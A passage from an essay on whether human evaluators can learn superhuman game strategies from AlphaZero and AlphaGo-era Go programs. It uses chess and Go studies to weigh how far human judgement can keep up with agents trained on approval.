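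This is the most direct evidence that teaching can raise the limit human understanding sets on strategy. If the coach learns why a strange pawn move works, he can give it a high score when his pupil plays it. But only four players took part, and elite grandmasters are probably among the people best able to learn from AlphaZero. Solving a selected position is also easier than judging an unfamiliar move during a game, when nothing signals that a new concept applies. The players improved on particular concepts, so we can't infer how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could absorb.

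*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers many more players, analysing more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It compares each move's chance of leading to a win, as estimated by a superhuman program, with that of the program's own choice. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before, and such moves became associated with better decisions.

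AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the data end in 2021, so professionals took up at least some of the stronger strategy within about five years. The timing suggests that they learned from the programs, though there could be other causes. Better play also doesn't prove better understanding, because some players may have memorised a program's moves without knowing why they work. A coach who had only memorised them could reward those moves in familiar positions but might misjudge the same idea in a new one.

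Five years is a long time compared with how long a program can take to train. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee after three days of training. If an agent kept discovering new strategies at anything like that speed, its evaluators would fall behind even if they could eventually learn each one. Developers could slow the agent's training to let the evaluators catch up, but the agent would then lose much of its advantage over one trained on outcomes.

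In both games, the programs that people learned from had learned from wins and losses. A human evaluator can learn a strategy from such a program and then approve when another agent uses that strategy. Results come too slowly to train a program this way to run a company or choose a career, so the better strategy would have to come from somewhere else. Go players can also test a lesson in their next game, whereas a bad lesson in business strategy could lead an evaluator to approve of bad plans for years.
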